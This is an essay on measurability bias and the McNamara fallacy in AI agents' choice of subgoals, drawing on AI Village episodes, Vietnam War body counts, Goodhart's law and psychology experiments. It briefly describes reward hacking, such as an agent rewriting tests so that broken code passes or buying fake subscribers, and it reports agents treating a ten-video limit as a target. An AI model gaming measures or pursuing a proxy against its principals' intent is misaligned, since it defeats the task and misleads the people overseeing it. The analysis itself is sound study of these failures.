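# Measurability bias and the McNamara fallacy in AI agents' choice of subgoals

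## What the McNamara fallacy is and how an AI agent could commit it

The McNamara fallacy means making decisions based on what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant or unreal. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, whose department tracked the Vietnam War through statistics such as the body count. Most writing on the fallacy concerns managers and officials, but AI agents can make the same mistake. These agents are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. People often give them a vague aim and let them decide what to work on, which leaves room for the fallacy.

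A small example comes from the AI Village, a public project in which AI Digest gives agents their own computers and a group chat and sets them open-ended goals. On 18 May 2026 the staff asked the agents to run YouTube channels. They asked for quality instead of quantity and allowed between one and ten videos per channel (the full message is in AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!*, 2026). By the end of the first day several agents had published ten, and one marked its tenth with the words "MAXIMUM GOAL ACHIEVED", although the staff had set ten as a limit and not as a goal.

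The staff's message and the agents' quoted words are first-hand evidence. The account around them is weaker evidence because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote it, and it carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. The Village also runs only one instance of each model and has no control group, so an episode from it can show that an agent made a certain choice, but not how often agents make that choice.

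### Yankelovich's four steps

Daniel Yankelovich, an American social scientist who had founded a marketing and research firm, coined the term "McNamara fallacy" in 1971. He described it in four steps. First, people measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought fine as far as it went. Second, they disregard what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary number, which he called artificial and misleading. Third, they presume that what is hard to measure is not very important, which he called blindness. Finally, they say that "what can't be easily measured doesn't exist", which he called suicide.

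Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* transcribes the passage from the trade magazine *Sales Management* and gives a one-sentence definition that includes motive. On that definition, someone facing a complex problem full of intangibles measures only the parts that are easy to quantify, either because the other parts are difficult or because they seem unimportant or non-existent. These motives differ, since an official may know that public trust matters but leave it out for lack of a way to measure it. Likewise, an agent that makes ten videos may have mistaken the count for the goal, or it may have had no other way to judge its progress. The videos would look the same in both cases. The agent's own remarks can help distinguish them, though a language model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its behaviour.

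Yankelovich used the passage in "The New Odds", a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York dated 15 October 1971. It appeared in print a month later, on page 26 of *Sales Management* for 15 November 1971, in an article called "Interpreting the New Life Styles". Some copies of the quotation, such as the one in Stavrow's *The McNamara Fallacy*, credit it instead to a 1972 publication called "Corporate Priorities", which probably reused it. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) also mentions a speech by Yankelovich to the club, citing the *Wall Street Journal* of 24 November 1971, but it does not discuss the fallacy, so it is better evidence that he spoke there than that he used this wording.

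It is also doubtful that Yankelovich was thinking mainly of the Vietnam War. His audience was marketers, and he presented the fallacy as a weakness in a method that both business and government had celebrated. A reader's comment on the newsletter Sketchplanations, which cites the magazine article, traces the name to Yankelovich's work with Ford when McNamara was there. The comment is weak evidence, but it is reason enough to treat Vietnam as the fallacy's best-known example rather than its origin.

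### Fischer's quantitative fallacy

The idea was in print before Yankelovich named it. In *Historians' Fallacies*, David Hackett Fischer (1970) described a "quantitative fallacy", the idea that "the facts which count best count most". Fischer thought historians should count everything they could, by the best statistical method available, but he objected to treating countability as a test of importance.

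One of Fischer's examples is a study of social class in revolutionary America by the historian Jackson Main. Main counted property, income and occupations, and concluded that class rested more on property than on inherited status. Fischer granted that this was true to some degree. But inherited status works through things like deference, which are much harder to count than acres, so the method biased the answer towards property. Fischer compared the habit to a story he took from the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, in which a drunkard drops his key some distance from a street lamp but looks for it under the lamp because the light is better there.

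As a remedy, Fischer proposed judging importance by the problem rather than by the tools for solving it. This advice is harder for an agent to follow than for a historian, because an agent knows the state of its work mainly through its tools.

### From a mandate to subgoals

A mandate is the instruction that states what an agent is to achieve. A subgoal is a smaller goal that the agent pursues as a step towards it. In a typical agent, the software puts the mandate into the text that the model reads, and the model writes a plan. The model then issues an action, such as opening a page or sending an email. The software carries out the action and returns the result as text or a picture of the screen, which the model reads before issuing the next action. This loop may run for hours. The results mostly show whether the agent's own actions worked, such as whether an email was sent, a file was saved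 or a page loaded. The loop contains no measure of the aim itself unless somebody supplies one.

On 20 October 2025, the Village staff gave the agents the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) prints the full message, which included no country, target number or test of success. The agents had a week, with a possible extension to two. According to the AI-written summary, they built a benefits screener (a web page that helps people find public programmes they may qualify for) and prepared a campaign of Reddit posts. When Reddit blocked them, they emailed more than 50 organisations.

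The table sets the screener and the emails beside three subgoals that the same mandate would have allowed. The entries are illustrations, not measurements.

| Subgoal | Number available the same day | Number available after months or years | What may never yield a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email charities about a tool | Emails sent | Partnerships | Whether a charity gave better advice as a result |
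| Build a benefits screener | Programmes listed | Families that claimed a benefit | How many would have claimed it anyway |
| Raise money for cash transfers | Dollars pledged | Household spending, from a survey | What the donors would otherwise have funded |
| Help a ministry repair its payment system | Perhaps meetings held | Payments that arrive on time | How much of the repair was due to the agent |
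| Persuade officials to drop a harmful policy | None | Perhaps a vote | Whether the argument changed anyone's mind |

Most of the numbers in the same-day column count what the agent did, while the later ones depend on what other people did. An agent can send more emails at any time, but it can't form partnerships unless others agree. A number that stands in for a hard-to-measure aim is called a proxy, and the proxies available soonest tend to be the most weakly related to the aim. In the Village case, the number of emails sent passed 60 without a single substantive reply, according to the summary, though the rising count would have looked like progress throughout.

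People with far more time and expertise make similar choices. Jerry Muller (2019), in the paperback preface to *The Tyranny of Metrics*, uses the term "measurability bias" for "the tendency to prefer options simply because they can more easily be measured". His example from foreign aid resembles the poverty mandate. American development aid once helped countries set up whole water management systems, with dams, irrigation and policies to discourage hoarding and pollution. Then Congress pressed for measurable results, funding came to depend on performance, and the money moved towards taps and toilets, which are easy to count.

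Measurability bias is an agent's tendency to choose a goal because progress on it can be counted, beyond what the goal's value justifies. The McNamara fallacy also includes treating what can't be counted as unimportant or unreal. An agent can have the bias without holding any view about uncountable work, so the bias is easier to find in a log of actions than the fallacy is.

Vague mandates probably make the problem worse. Manheim (2020), writing about human organisations in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says people are often tempted, partly because of cost, to settle for outcomes that are easy to measure. For instance, it is easier to count a programmer's lines of code than to judge how well the code performs. He thinks people give in to this temptation especially often when their goals are incoherent or under-specified, because the vagueness makes them lose sight of the purpose. He adds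 that when the real outcomes arrive too late to be recorded, the relationship between the intermediate numbers and the final goal may be unknown. The poverty mandate had both problems, because its aim was open-ended and its deadline was days away.

Still, email had other attractions besides being easy to count. The agents could send it with the tools they had, they could finish a batch before the deadline, and they turned to it only after Reddit's network security had blocked them. Work that is easy to count is often also easy to do, so a countable subgoal is not, on its own, evidence that the agent chose it because it was countable.

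### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and reward hacking

Measurability bias concerns which goal an agent or a person chooses. Three better-known ideas concern what happens once a measure is already a target.

Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart, originally stated that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law covers relationships that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Changing the rules to exploit such a relationship may remove its basis. Most people know the law through the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

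A measure can fail in this way without any cheating. In the general population, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Manheim points out that the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest. A coach who recruits on height alone gets less and less skill for each extra inch. Manheim and Garrabrant call the general failure over-optimisation, or using a metric to improve a system to the point where improving the metric further is useless or harmful.

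Campbell's law, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that rewarding people based on a metric distorts their behaviour and leads them to exploit the metric. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for the number of questions asked. The students then ask questions to earn marks, and these questions get in the way of learning.

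In machine learning, reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure in a way that defeats the task's purpose. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program might instead rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes.

Muller gives an example from advertising in which measurability bias came first and corruption of the measure followed. Companies moved their spending from billboards, newspapers and television to online advertisements because they could measure clicks but not the effect of a billboard. Once advertising money depended on clicks, fraudsters built fake websites and used bots to generate them, which made a click worse evidence of a customer's interest. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe this kind of corruption.

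An agent can also commit the McNamara fallacy without hacking a measure, and vice versa. The agents that stopped at ten videos had made all ten, so their count was accurate, but the staff had asked for something else. If an agent's mandate is to gain as many subscribers as possible and it buys fake ones, it has hacked a measure it did not choose. The two problems also need different remedies. A better audit of subscribers would catch the fake accounts, but auditing the number of videos would not have improved their quality.

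### When a countable subgoal is the better choice

It can still be reasonable for an agent to choose a subgoal with a number attached. A number that is available quickly lets an agent notice that an approach is failing and drop it. Manheim lists immediacy among the properties that a good metric should have, since it allows people to apply feedback quickly. In the table above, dollars pledged for cash transfers are easy to count and also fairly close to the aim, so an agent that chose this subgoal might be right. Muller also says that his book is not about the evils of measurement.

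Fischer named the opposite mistake the antinomian fallacy, the idea that the facts easiest to count matter least. He quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who held that almost all important questions are important precisely because they have no quantitative answer, and calls this position absurd. An agent that avoided numbers on principle would be following a rule no better than that of an agent that pursued them.

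Let *v* be what an hour on a subgoal contributes to the aim, and let *f* be the extra benefit of feedback, which is larger when progress is countable. A sensible agent picks the subgoal with the highest *v* + *f*. A biased agent adds a further weight *b* to countable subgoals, which does nothing to advance the aim. Suppose that repairing a ministry's payment system has *v* = 10 and *f* = 0, while emailing charities has *v* = 4 and *f* = 3. The repair wins by 10 to 7, and an agent will prefer the emails only if *b* is greater than 3. If the repair had *v* = 6 instead, an unbiased agent would correctly choose the emails.

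### Three questions for each case

Three questions together distinguish measurability bias from related problems. An evaluator can answer them, at least roughly, from an agent's mandate and a record of its work, even though nobody can read *v*, *f* or *b* directly from a log of the agent's actions.

1. Did the mandate contain an aim that is hard to measure? If someone asks for a thousand followers and wants nothing more, an agent that chases followers is doing its job.

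2. Did the agent receive the count or choose it? A given count is a number that the mandate or the grader sets as the target. A chosen count is one that the agent takes as its target without being told to. When a given count leads an agent astray, much of the fault lies with whoever set it. Only a chosen count is direct evidence about the agent's own selection of goals.

3. Did effort move away from the aim? An agent may keep a tally and still do the work well. The bias does harm when hours go to raising the number that would have served the aim better elsewhere.

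For the YouTube channels the answers are fairly plain. The aim that was hard to measure was quality. The message gave ten only as a limit, so the agents that made it a target chose that count themselves. Making ten videos in a day, some of them under a minute and a half long, left little time for quality. The poverty emails are harder to judge. The aim was certainly hard to measure and nobody had told the agents to count emails, but they spent much of those two weeks on broken links and failed logins. Without the emails, they might have spent the same hours on more of those problems rather than on anything better for the poor.

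## Body counts in the Vietnam War

The United States fought in Vietnam to keep a non-communist government in power in the South. Its opponents were the Viet Cong, a guerrilla force with a political organisation in South Vietnam's villages, and the regular army of communist North Vietnam. American combat units arrived in 1965 under the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), which General William Westmoreland led from 1964 to 1968. They had all left by 1973, and South Vietnam fell in 1975.

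*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its progress in Vietnam, begins with the Normandy landings of 1944. Commanders there could tell whether they were winning from the ground they held and the Germans they had killed or captured, because both led towards victory. In Vietnam, holding ground and killing or capturing the enemy did not reliably lead towards victory. The aim was political, and Daddis described it in an interview on OUPblog as a "stable and independent non-communist government in Saigon".

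Operation Attleboro illustrates the difficulty. In autumn 1966, American units fought a Viet Cong division in Tay Ninh province for about two months and reported 1,016 enemy casualties. The division withdrew towards its bases in Cambodia and quietly returned after the Americans left. Daddis concludes that the operation never broke the Viet Cong's political hold on the province.

### McNamara's methods at Ford and the Pentagon

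McNamara learned to manage with statistics during the Second World War, when he analysed operations for the US Army Air Forces. Ford hired him and nine of his wartime colleagues in 1946 to bring its finances under control, and he became the company's president in 1960. At the Pentagon he had analysts compare weapons and forces by what each would cost and achieve. These methods suited a car company, whose profits measure much of its success, but the war in Vietnam had no equivalent of profit.

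According to Moïse's *The War in Numbers*, McNamara was still eager for briefings full of statistics and had a startling ability to remember them. But the figures Americans could collect most accurately covered their own side's efforts, such as the number of fortified hamlets built, and not the changing balance between the government and the insurgents.

Some of these figures made the work worse. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. A Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols recalled that his boats then went where fishing boats were most crowded, instead of where they were most likely to find the Viet Cong.

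### From attrition to the crossover point

Westmoreland thought he had to defeat the enemy's large units before the government could secure the villages. He compared South Vietnam to a house, with guerrillas and political agents as termites eating at the foundations and the large units as "bully boys" waiting outside with crowbars. American troops would keep the large units away so that South Vietnamese forces could deal with the guerrillas and political agents.

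The US government never allowed a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, so American forces could not capture the places that supplied these units. Instead they tried to kill soldiers inside South Vietnam faster than the enemy could replace them. Officials called the point at which losses would overtake replacements the "crossover point", and they had to count the dead to know whether they had reached it.

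If *S* is the enemy's strength at the start of a month, *R* the number of new soldiers and *L* the losses, then strength at the end of the month is *S* + *R* − *L*. Enemy strength falls only if *L* is greater than *R*.

MACV estimated *L* mainly from the body count. It assumed that for every 100 known dead, another 28 soldiers would later die of their wounds or be permanently disabled, and by 1967 it had raised this figure to 35. Suppose the enemy could field 6,400 new soldiers a month. With the figure at 28, the Americans would reach the crossover point at 5,000 bodies a month. Raising it to 35 would lower that number to about 4,740, even if nothing changed on the battlefield. An inflated count would matter more. If the true number of dead were 29 percent lower than reported, 5,000 reported bodies would mean about 4,540 losses with the figure at 28, and the enemy would be growing by almost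 1,900 soldiers a month.

MACV knew even less about *S*. From May 1966 to October 1967 it put the number of guerrillas and militia at exactly 112,760, a figure that Moïse says did not deserve to be called even a guess. This is close to what Yankelovich meant by giving something hard to measure an arbitrary number. In 1967, when intelligence officers found that the true total was much higher, Westmoreland and his deputy worried about how the press would react and suggested leaving out the militias. The next published total was 235,852, down from 295,840. It excluded both the militias and the political organisation, whose members ran villages for the Viet Cong and mattered most to the political aim.

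The crossover point had become an official goal in February 1966. At a conference in Honolulu, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave Westmoreland six goals for the year:

- increase the population living in secure areas by 10 percent
- increase the critical roads and railways open for use by 20 percent
- increase the destruction of enemy base areas by 30 percent
- pacify another 235,000 people, which meant bringing them under government control
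- defend the political and population centres that the government already held
- inflict losses as fast as the enemy could put soldiers into the field.

Westmoreland gave the last goal the highest priority. MACV's report for June recorded a gain of only 0.1 percent in the secure population, and by the middle of the year MACV had not met any of the six goals.

### How units produced the count

After a fight, soldiers counted the bodies they could find and their officers reported the total up the chain of command. MACV's 1966 rules let them count any dead male "of fighting age" and anyone else known to have carried arms. This meant they could count an unarmed farmer of the right age. Soldiers rarely marked the bodies, so another patrol could count them again. Artillery strikes might leave no whole bodies, and units sometimes counted canteens instead.

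Headquarters often wanted a body count before anyone could have known it. When a siege of the Special Forces camp at Pleiku ended in late 1965, MACV's chief of staff demanded a count for a briefing. Major Charles Beckwith, who commanded the camp, replied that his men had not yet been outside the wire. By the time he reported 40 enemy casualties, officials in Saigon had announced five times as many. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led a battalion in Vietnam and later commanded US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled similar demands over the radio. When he said he did not know the body count, the caller would tell him to make one up.

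Officers had good reason to report high body counts. Moïse writes that failing to do so hurt their chances of promotion, and that tours of duty rarely lasted more than a year. Winning over a village could take much longer. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two of McNamara's systems analysts, later said that officers faced no penalty for overstating enemy losses, but a low count could bring sharp questions about American casualties.

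The 25th Infantry Division turned the count into a contest called "Best of the Pack". A platoon earned 10 points for each "possible body count", 100 for a captured heavy weapon and 200 for a captured tactical radio. It lost 500 points for each American killed, so 50 possible bodies offset one American death. As Daddis describes the contest, platoons earned no points for making a village safer.

Civilians were counted as enemy dead because the rules were loose, guerrillas were hard to tell from villagers, and some reports were deliberately false. Philip Caputo, a Marine lieutenant who became a journalist, remembered the rule of thumb as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC". In Operation Speedy Express (1968–69), the Army claimed more than 10,000 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons. Its inspector general estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

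### Kinnard's survey and the accuracy of the count

The best-known evidence that body counts were inflated comes from Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who became a political scientist. In 1974 he sent an anonymous questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and he published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). About 64 percent of the generals (roughly 111) replied. Of these, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio (enemy dead for each American or allied death) a "misleading device to estimate progress". Jones (2026) cites these figures in a review for the US Army War College.

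The phrase "grossly exaggerated" comes from an individual comment, though some retellings attribute it to 61 percent of the generals. Other comments were just as harsh. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes a general who wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" (removal from command).

The survey recorded what senior officers believed and did not measure the size of the error. McNamara's Systems Analysis office estimated enemy deaths at 29 percent below MACV's figure for 1966 and 34 percent below its figure for 1967. A lower estimate of the error, published in War on the Rocks, is that the counts were probably off by no more than 15 or 20 percent. Moïse doubts that MACV exaggerated total enemy losses at all. Many enemy soldiers died from disease, bombing or artillery where no American could count them, and he thinks these deaths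 at least roughly balanced the false claims.

These views are compatible, since individual reports may be invented while the total comes out roughly right by luck. But even an accurate total would not have made the body count a good measure of progress. Enthoven and Smith's office found that, whatever the Americans and their allies did, the enemy lost large numbers of men only when it chose to stand and fight. North Vietnam and the Viet Cong could therefore keep their losses at a level they could sustain, so the crossover point depended on their decisions about both recruitment and fighting.

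### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In January 1967 the Americans introduced a measure that was closer to the political aim. The Hamlet Evaluation System rated each hamlet in South Vietnam on its security and on social and economic conditions, such as schools and health care. It then placed the hamlet in one of six categories. Moïse gives the following numbers of hamlets:

| Category | Meaning | January 1967 | January 1968 | January 1970 |
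|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Viet Cong essentially gone, government working well | 156 | 239 | 440 |
| B | Government control reasonably secure | 1,522 | 1,764 | 5,613 |
| C | As B, but generally weaker | 3,022 | 3,328 | 3,121 |
| D | Significant Viet Cong presence at night | 2,347 | 2,239 | 1,471 |
| E | Viet Cong dominant at night, government weak by day | 903 | 438 | 96 |
| VC | Viet Cong in full control | 3,880 | 3,838 | 599 |

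The share of hamlets in the top three categories rose from 40 percent in 1967 to 45 percent a year later, fell back to 40 percent after the communists' Tet Offensive of early 1968, and reached 81 percent in 1970. The drop after Tet suggests that the ratings could reflect setbacks.

The hamlet ratings were still too favourable. Officers whose careers depended on progress in an area could influence its ratings. The South Vietnamese government also left some hamlets under full Viet Cong control off its lists, so the rating system missed them at first. Even so, Moïse thinks the ratings were probably more realistic than the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength.

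The total for the top three categories also did not show how shallow the government's control was. Under "fast-and-thin" pacification, the government tried to gain at least superficial control of as many hamlets as possible before strengthening its hold on any of them. By 1970 fewer than 4 percent of hamlets were in category A. A hamlet could count as secure even if its people felt no loyalty to Saigon. By 1972 the war had become more conventional, and the Americans were judging it mainly by the movement of battle lines.

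### McNamara or the military command?

The usual story is that McNamara imposed his methods on the Army and so caused it to use body counts. Small Wars Journal's *The On-Going Battle for the Soul of the Army*, for instance, describes the crossover point as one of his metrics. Some evidence supports the usual story. McNamara and Rusk put the goal in writing at Honolulu, and Daddis says that MACV embraced McNamara's advice to measure everything measurable. In October 1966, McNamara visited a division and complained that its body count was lower than another unit's.

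McNamara could also reject numbers he disliked. In October 1963 State Department analysts used the kind of statistics he trusted to argue that the war was going badly. He was furious and asked Rusk to make sure it did not happen again, although by December he was admitting they were right. In this case, his refusal to accept what the statistics implied was a bigger problem than his reliance on them.

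But Westmoreland developed the strategy that required a body count. He did so in late 1965, before the Honolulu conference, and McNamara and Rusk then endorsed it. In his 1995 memoir, McNamara said the count began because "one of Westy's objectives" was to reach the crossover point. McNamara had an obvious interest in saying so, but the order of events supports him. Moïse also doubts that the military would have relied much less on statistics without McNamara, since its briefings remained full of them long after he left.

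Westmoreland had heard other advice. In March 1966 a study commissioned by the Army's chief of staff argued that the war would be won or lost in the villages. MACV recommended downgrading it to a "conceptual document". Victor Krulak, a Marine general, warned McNamara that killing guerrillas could do more harm than good if it devastated friendly areas. The Marines placed small units in villages to work with local militia, and Krulak admitted progress there was harder to quantify. Westmoreland replied that this approach would take too many troops and leave the enemy's large units free to attack. His objection had some merit, because those units were a threat in parts of the country.

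McNamara also had private doubts. In December 1965, when President Johnson asked him whether there was "no sure victory" whatever they did militarily, McNamara agreed and said, "We have been too optimistic." In September 1966 he told Johnson that progress in pacification had been "negligible", and later that autumn he reported that he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon. He was displeased by the division's low count that same autumn, so a person can apparently keep pressing for a number after losing confidence that it will bring success.

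Daddis argues that the Army did not rely on the body count alone. MACV also tracked air sorties, captured weapons, the security of roads and dozens of other things. One briefing in November 1966 listed 40,660 rounds of naval gunfire and 167 million leaflets, but nobody explained what either had achieved. Daddis argues that the Army collected too much data without working out which measures were relevant to its objectives. He acknowledges that the body count still came to matter most in 1966, because it fitted both Westmoreland's strategy and the Army's idea of success. It was also the main measure for which MACV rewarded its officers.

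The Army had better signs of progress available than body counts. Major Robert Osborn, who had served in Quang Ngai province, told a symposium in 1966 that he looked at whether villagers warned soldiers about mines on the road. Robert Thompson, a British adviser, also recommended judging progress by the information that people volunteered. The Army could easily have counted such warnings, so the difficulty of measurement does not fully explain why it preferred body counts.

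In a popular anecdote, McNamara commits the fallacy himself. In early 1962, the story goes, he was drawing up a list of measures for the war when Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, told him that it lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it because he could not measure it. The story is usually cited to Rufus Phillips's 2008 memoir *Why Vietnam Matters*. Phillips had worked under Lansdale in Vietnam and may well have heard the story from him, but one associate's account, published 46 years after the supposed conversation, is weak evidence of exactly what McNamara said or did.

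Lansdale's published criticism is a sounder source. In a 1977 collection, he complained of a "bookkeeper's mentality" and argued that the number of statistical reports kept pushing military leaders to give attrition more weight.

### Answers to the three questions

The mandate's aim, a South Vietnamese government that could survive, was hard to measure. The mandate was also vague. In Kinnard's survey, 68 percent of the generals said the war's objectives had been unclear to some degree.

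Whether decision-makers were given the body count as a measure or chose it themselves depended on their rank. Superiors set it for a platoon in the "Best of the Pack" contest and for most battalion commanders, but a senior officer had more freedom. HistoryNet quotes Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division for part of the war, as saying that he did not know its body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot".

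Westmoreland received six goals and put the crossover point first, so the body count was largely his own choice. This is some evidence of measurability bias, but he also had military reasons for fighting the large units, and his strategy required a body count whether or not he liked numbers. Probably the preference for battle came first, and the count then made it harder to change course.

The coastal patrols are the clearest case of effort moving away from the aim, because they searched crowded waters to raise their totals. On land, the pursuit of high body counts encouraged heavy use of artillery and bombing, which destroyed villages, created refugees and helped the Viet Cong to recruit. It is much less certain that the same effort spent in the villages would have saved South Vietnam, because its government was weak and North Vietnam was willing to keep sending troops.

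## How numbers sway people, and when counting is the better guide

Westmoreland had military reasons for wanting a body count, so the history of the war can't settle how much a liking for numbers affected his decisions. Experiments can separate these influences. In *Does counting change what counts?* (2024), Chang, Kirgios and colleagues asked people to choose between options that were each better on a different attribute, with one attribute described in numbers and the other in words or pictures. People tended to favour the option that was better on the attribute described in numbers, which the researchers call "quantification fixation".

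They preregistered all 21 of their experiments, meaning they recorded their planned analyses before collecting the data. Eight are in the main article, with 9,303 participants, and 13 are in a supplement, with 13,936.

### Choosing between two interns

In one experiment, 1,000 people imagined hiring a summer intern. The two candidates had interviewed equally well. One had an A in calculus and a B in management, and the other had a B in calculus and an A in management. Half of the participants saw the management grades as percentages (93–97% for the A and 83–87% for the B) and the calculus grades as letters. The other half saw the reverse.

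When the management grades were percentages, 83.8 percent of participants chose the candidate who was better at management, compared with 68.9 percent when the calculus grades were percentages.

Swapping the formats isolates the effect of the numbers. Most participants evidently thought management mattered more, but they were randomly assigned to a version, so this preference should have been about equally common in both groups. Both groups also saw the same candidates, and most people know roughly what percentage an A stands for. The remaining difference was which grade appeared as a number.

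The table gives the results of all eight experiments in the main article. Each row shows how many people chose one option when its better attribute was given as a number, and how many chose it when its worse attribute was given as a number.

| Choice | Option | Better attribute in numbers | Worse attribute in numbers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Higher rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
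| Intern | Better at management | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Promotion | Likelier to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Paid hiring task | Better at a maths game | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity, chosen in person | Better finances, weaker culture | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| New park, round numbers | More benefit, less efficient | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 |
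| New park, awkward numbers | More benefit, less efficient | 72.7% | 78.4% | −5.7 |
| Charity, national sample | Better finances, weaker culture | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

The promotion experiment had two other groups, which saw both attributes in the same format. The employee who was likelier to advance was chosen by 27.9 percent of participants when both attributes were numbers and 32.7 percent when both were words, a difference that could easily be chance. Putting only one attribute in numbers moved choices away from both figures, so the distortion came from mixing formats, not from numbers as such. Vague wording doesn't explain the distortion, because participants had a key that translated each phrase into a percentage.

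In the hiring task, participants picked a real worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker had answered correctly. They saw the candidates' scores in a maths game and in a game about judging angles. The maths score better predicted trivia performance, but people who saw it only as a bar graph relied on it less and earned 6 percent less.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. Chang and colleagues ran ads on Facebook and Instagram inviting people to vote between two charities. They wanted 1,000 participants but got only 236. The difference was 12.7 points in the expected direction, just short of statistical significance, but they still count this among the 20 experiments that demonstrate the effect.

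### Comparison fluency

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to "comparison fluency", or how easily people can use information to judge differences. If one employee has a 90 percent chance of staying and another has a 70 percent chance, a reader can subtract to find the difference. If the employees are instead described as "highly likely" and "likely" to stay, the reader has to decide how far apart those phrases are. People give more weight to differences that are easier to see.

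If this is right, numbers that are hard to compare should lose their advantage. To test this, the researchers asked 2,000 people to choose between two proposals for a park. Some saw scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values written as 51/68 and 23/92. The round numbers produced the usual effect, although it was smaller than in the other experiments. With the awkward fractions, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Awkward numbers also weakened the effect in a second experiment with different scores.

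In the charity experiment with a national sample, 602 American adults also answered four maths questions and rated how comfortable they were with numbers. Each extra point on the six-point comfort scale went with an increase of about 10 points in the effect, so being less comfortable with numbers seemed to protect people from relying on them too much. Skill at maths made no clear difference.

*Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* covers several rival explanations:

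- **Importance.** People might assume that an attribute matters more if somebody has bothered to put a number on it. But when 500 people said whether a restaurant's cost or its distance mattered more, 72.4 percent chose cost if it was to appear in dollars and 76.4 percent if it was to appear as icons.
- **Precision.** The effect was just as large when participants saw a range of prices, such as $25–45, instead of an exact one.
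- **Carelessness.** It persisted when participants had to wait ten seconds before choosing.
- **Memory.** Participants correctly recalled 93.3 percent of the numerical values and 91.7 percent of the others, a gap too small to explain much.

The researchers did not test whether people simply trust numbers more. They suspect the effect might reverse when putting a number on something feels distasteful, as in choosing a romantic partner, but they leave this to future work.

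Since these were single choices, participants could not use a number to track their progress afterwards, so the extra benefit of feedback, *f*, was zero. The results are therefore good evidence that people have a bias *b* towards what is countable, but weaker evidence about how large *b* is elsewhere. Each attribute in the experiments came with a clear description, whereas many real choices compare a number with something nobody has described. Chang and colleagues mention employers, who can count how diverse their staff are far more easily than they can tell whether everyone feels included. The participants also chose between two ready-made options, while an agent usually has to think of its own subgoals. Language models need separate tests too.

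### Formulas against experts

People can also rely on numbers too little. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for this in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares two ways of making predictions about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks about the case and perhaps discusses it with colleagues, while in the mechanical method, someone puts the information into a formula. For example, to predict whether a released prisoner will reoffend, a psychologist might read the file and form an impression, or someone might use a formula that adds up points for age and past convictions.

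Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the mechanical predictions were at least about as accurate as the experts'. Four decades later, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) looked at 136 studies and concluded that the mechanical method was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one.

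The standard figures come from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies. It found that mechanical predictions about health and behaviour were on average about 10 percent more accurate than clinical ones. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and clinical predictions in only 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two methods did about equally well. A summary quoted by Pollock in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives a lower figure for clinical predictions, with experts ahead in no more than 5 percent of the 136 studies.

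A tie also favours the formula, since it is usually cheaper than an expert and anyone can check how its answer was calculated. A formula also gives the same prediction each time it is applied to the same information, while an expert may be swayed by tiredness or a memorable recent case. Consistency would have mattered in the hiring task, where a rule of always picking the candidate with the higher maths score would have given the same answer whether the score was shown as a number or a bar graph.

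The mechanical method can include things that are hard to measure. Grove and Meehl count interviewers' ratings and people's descriptions of themselves among its inputs. An interviewer can judge how thoughtful a candidate is and record a score, and the formula then determines how much that score counts. This puts every attribute in the same format, a change that also removed the distortion in the promotion experiment. Yankelovich objected to giving arbitrary numbers to things that are hard to measure, but a rating need not be arbitrary if someone checks whether past ratings predicted later outcomes.

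### When nobody has measured the target

The studies that Meehl and Grove collected could compare formulas with human judgment only because somebody had measured the outcome, such as a later arrest or a confirmed diagnosis. They are strong evidence that formulas predict measured outcomes well, but they don't show whether those outcomes are the right ones to aim for.

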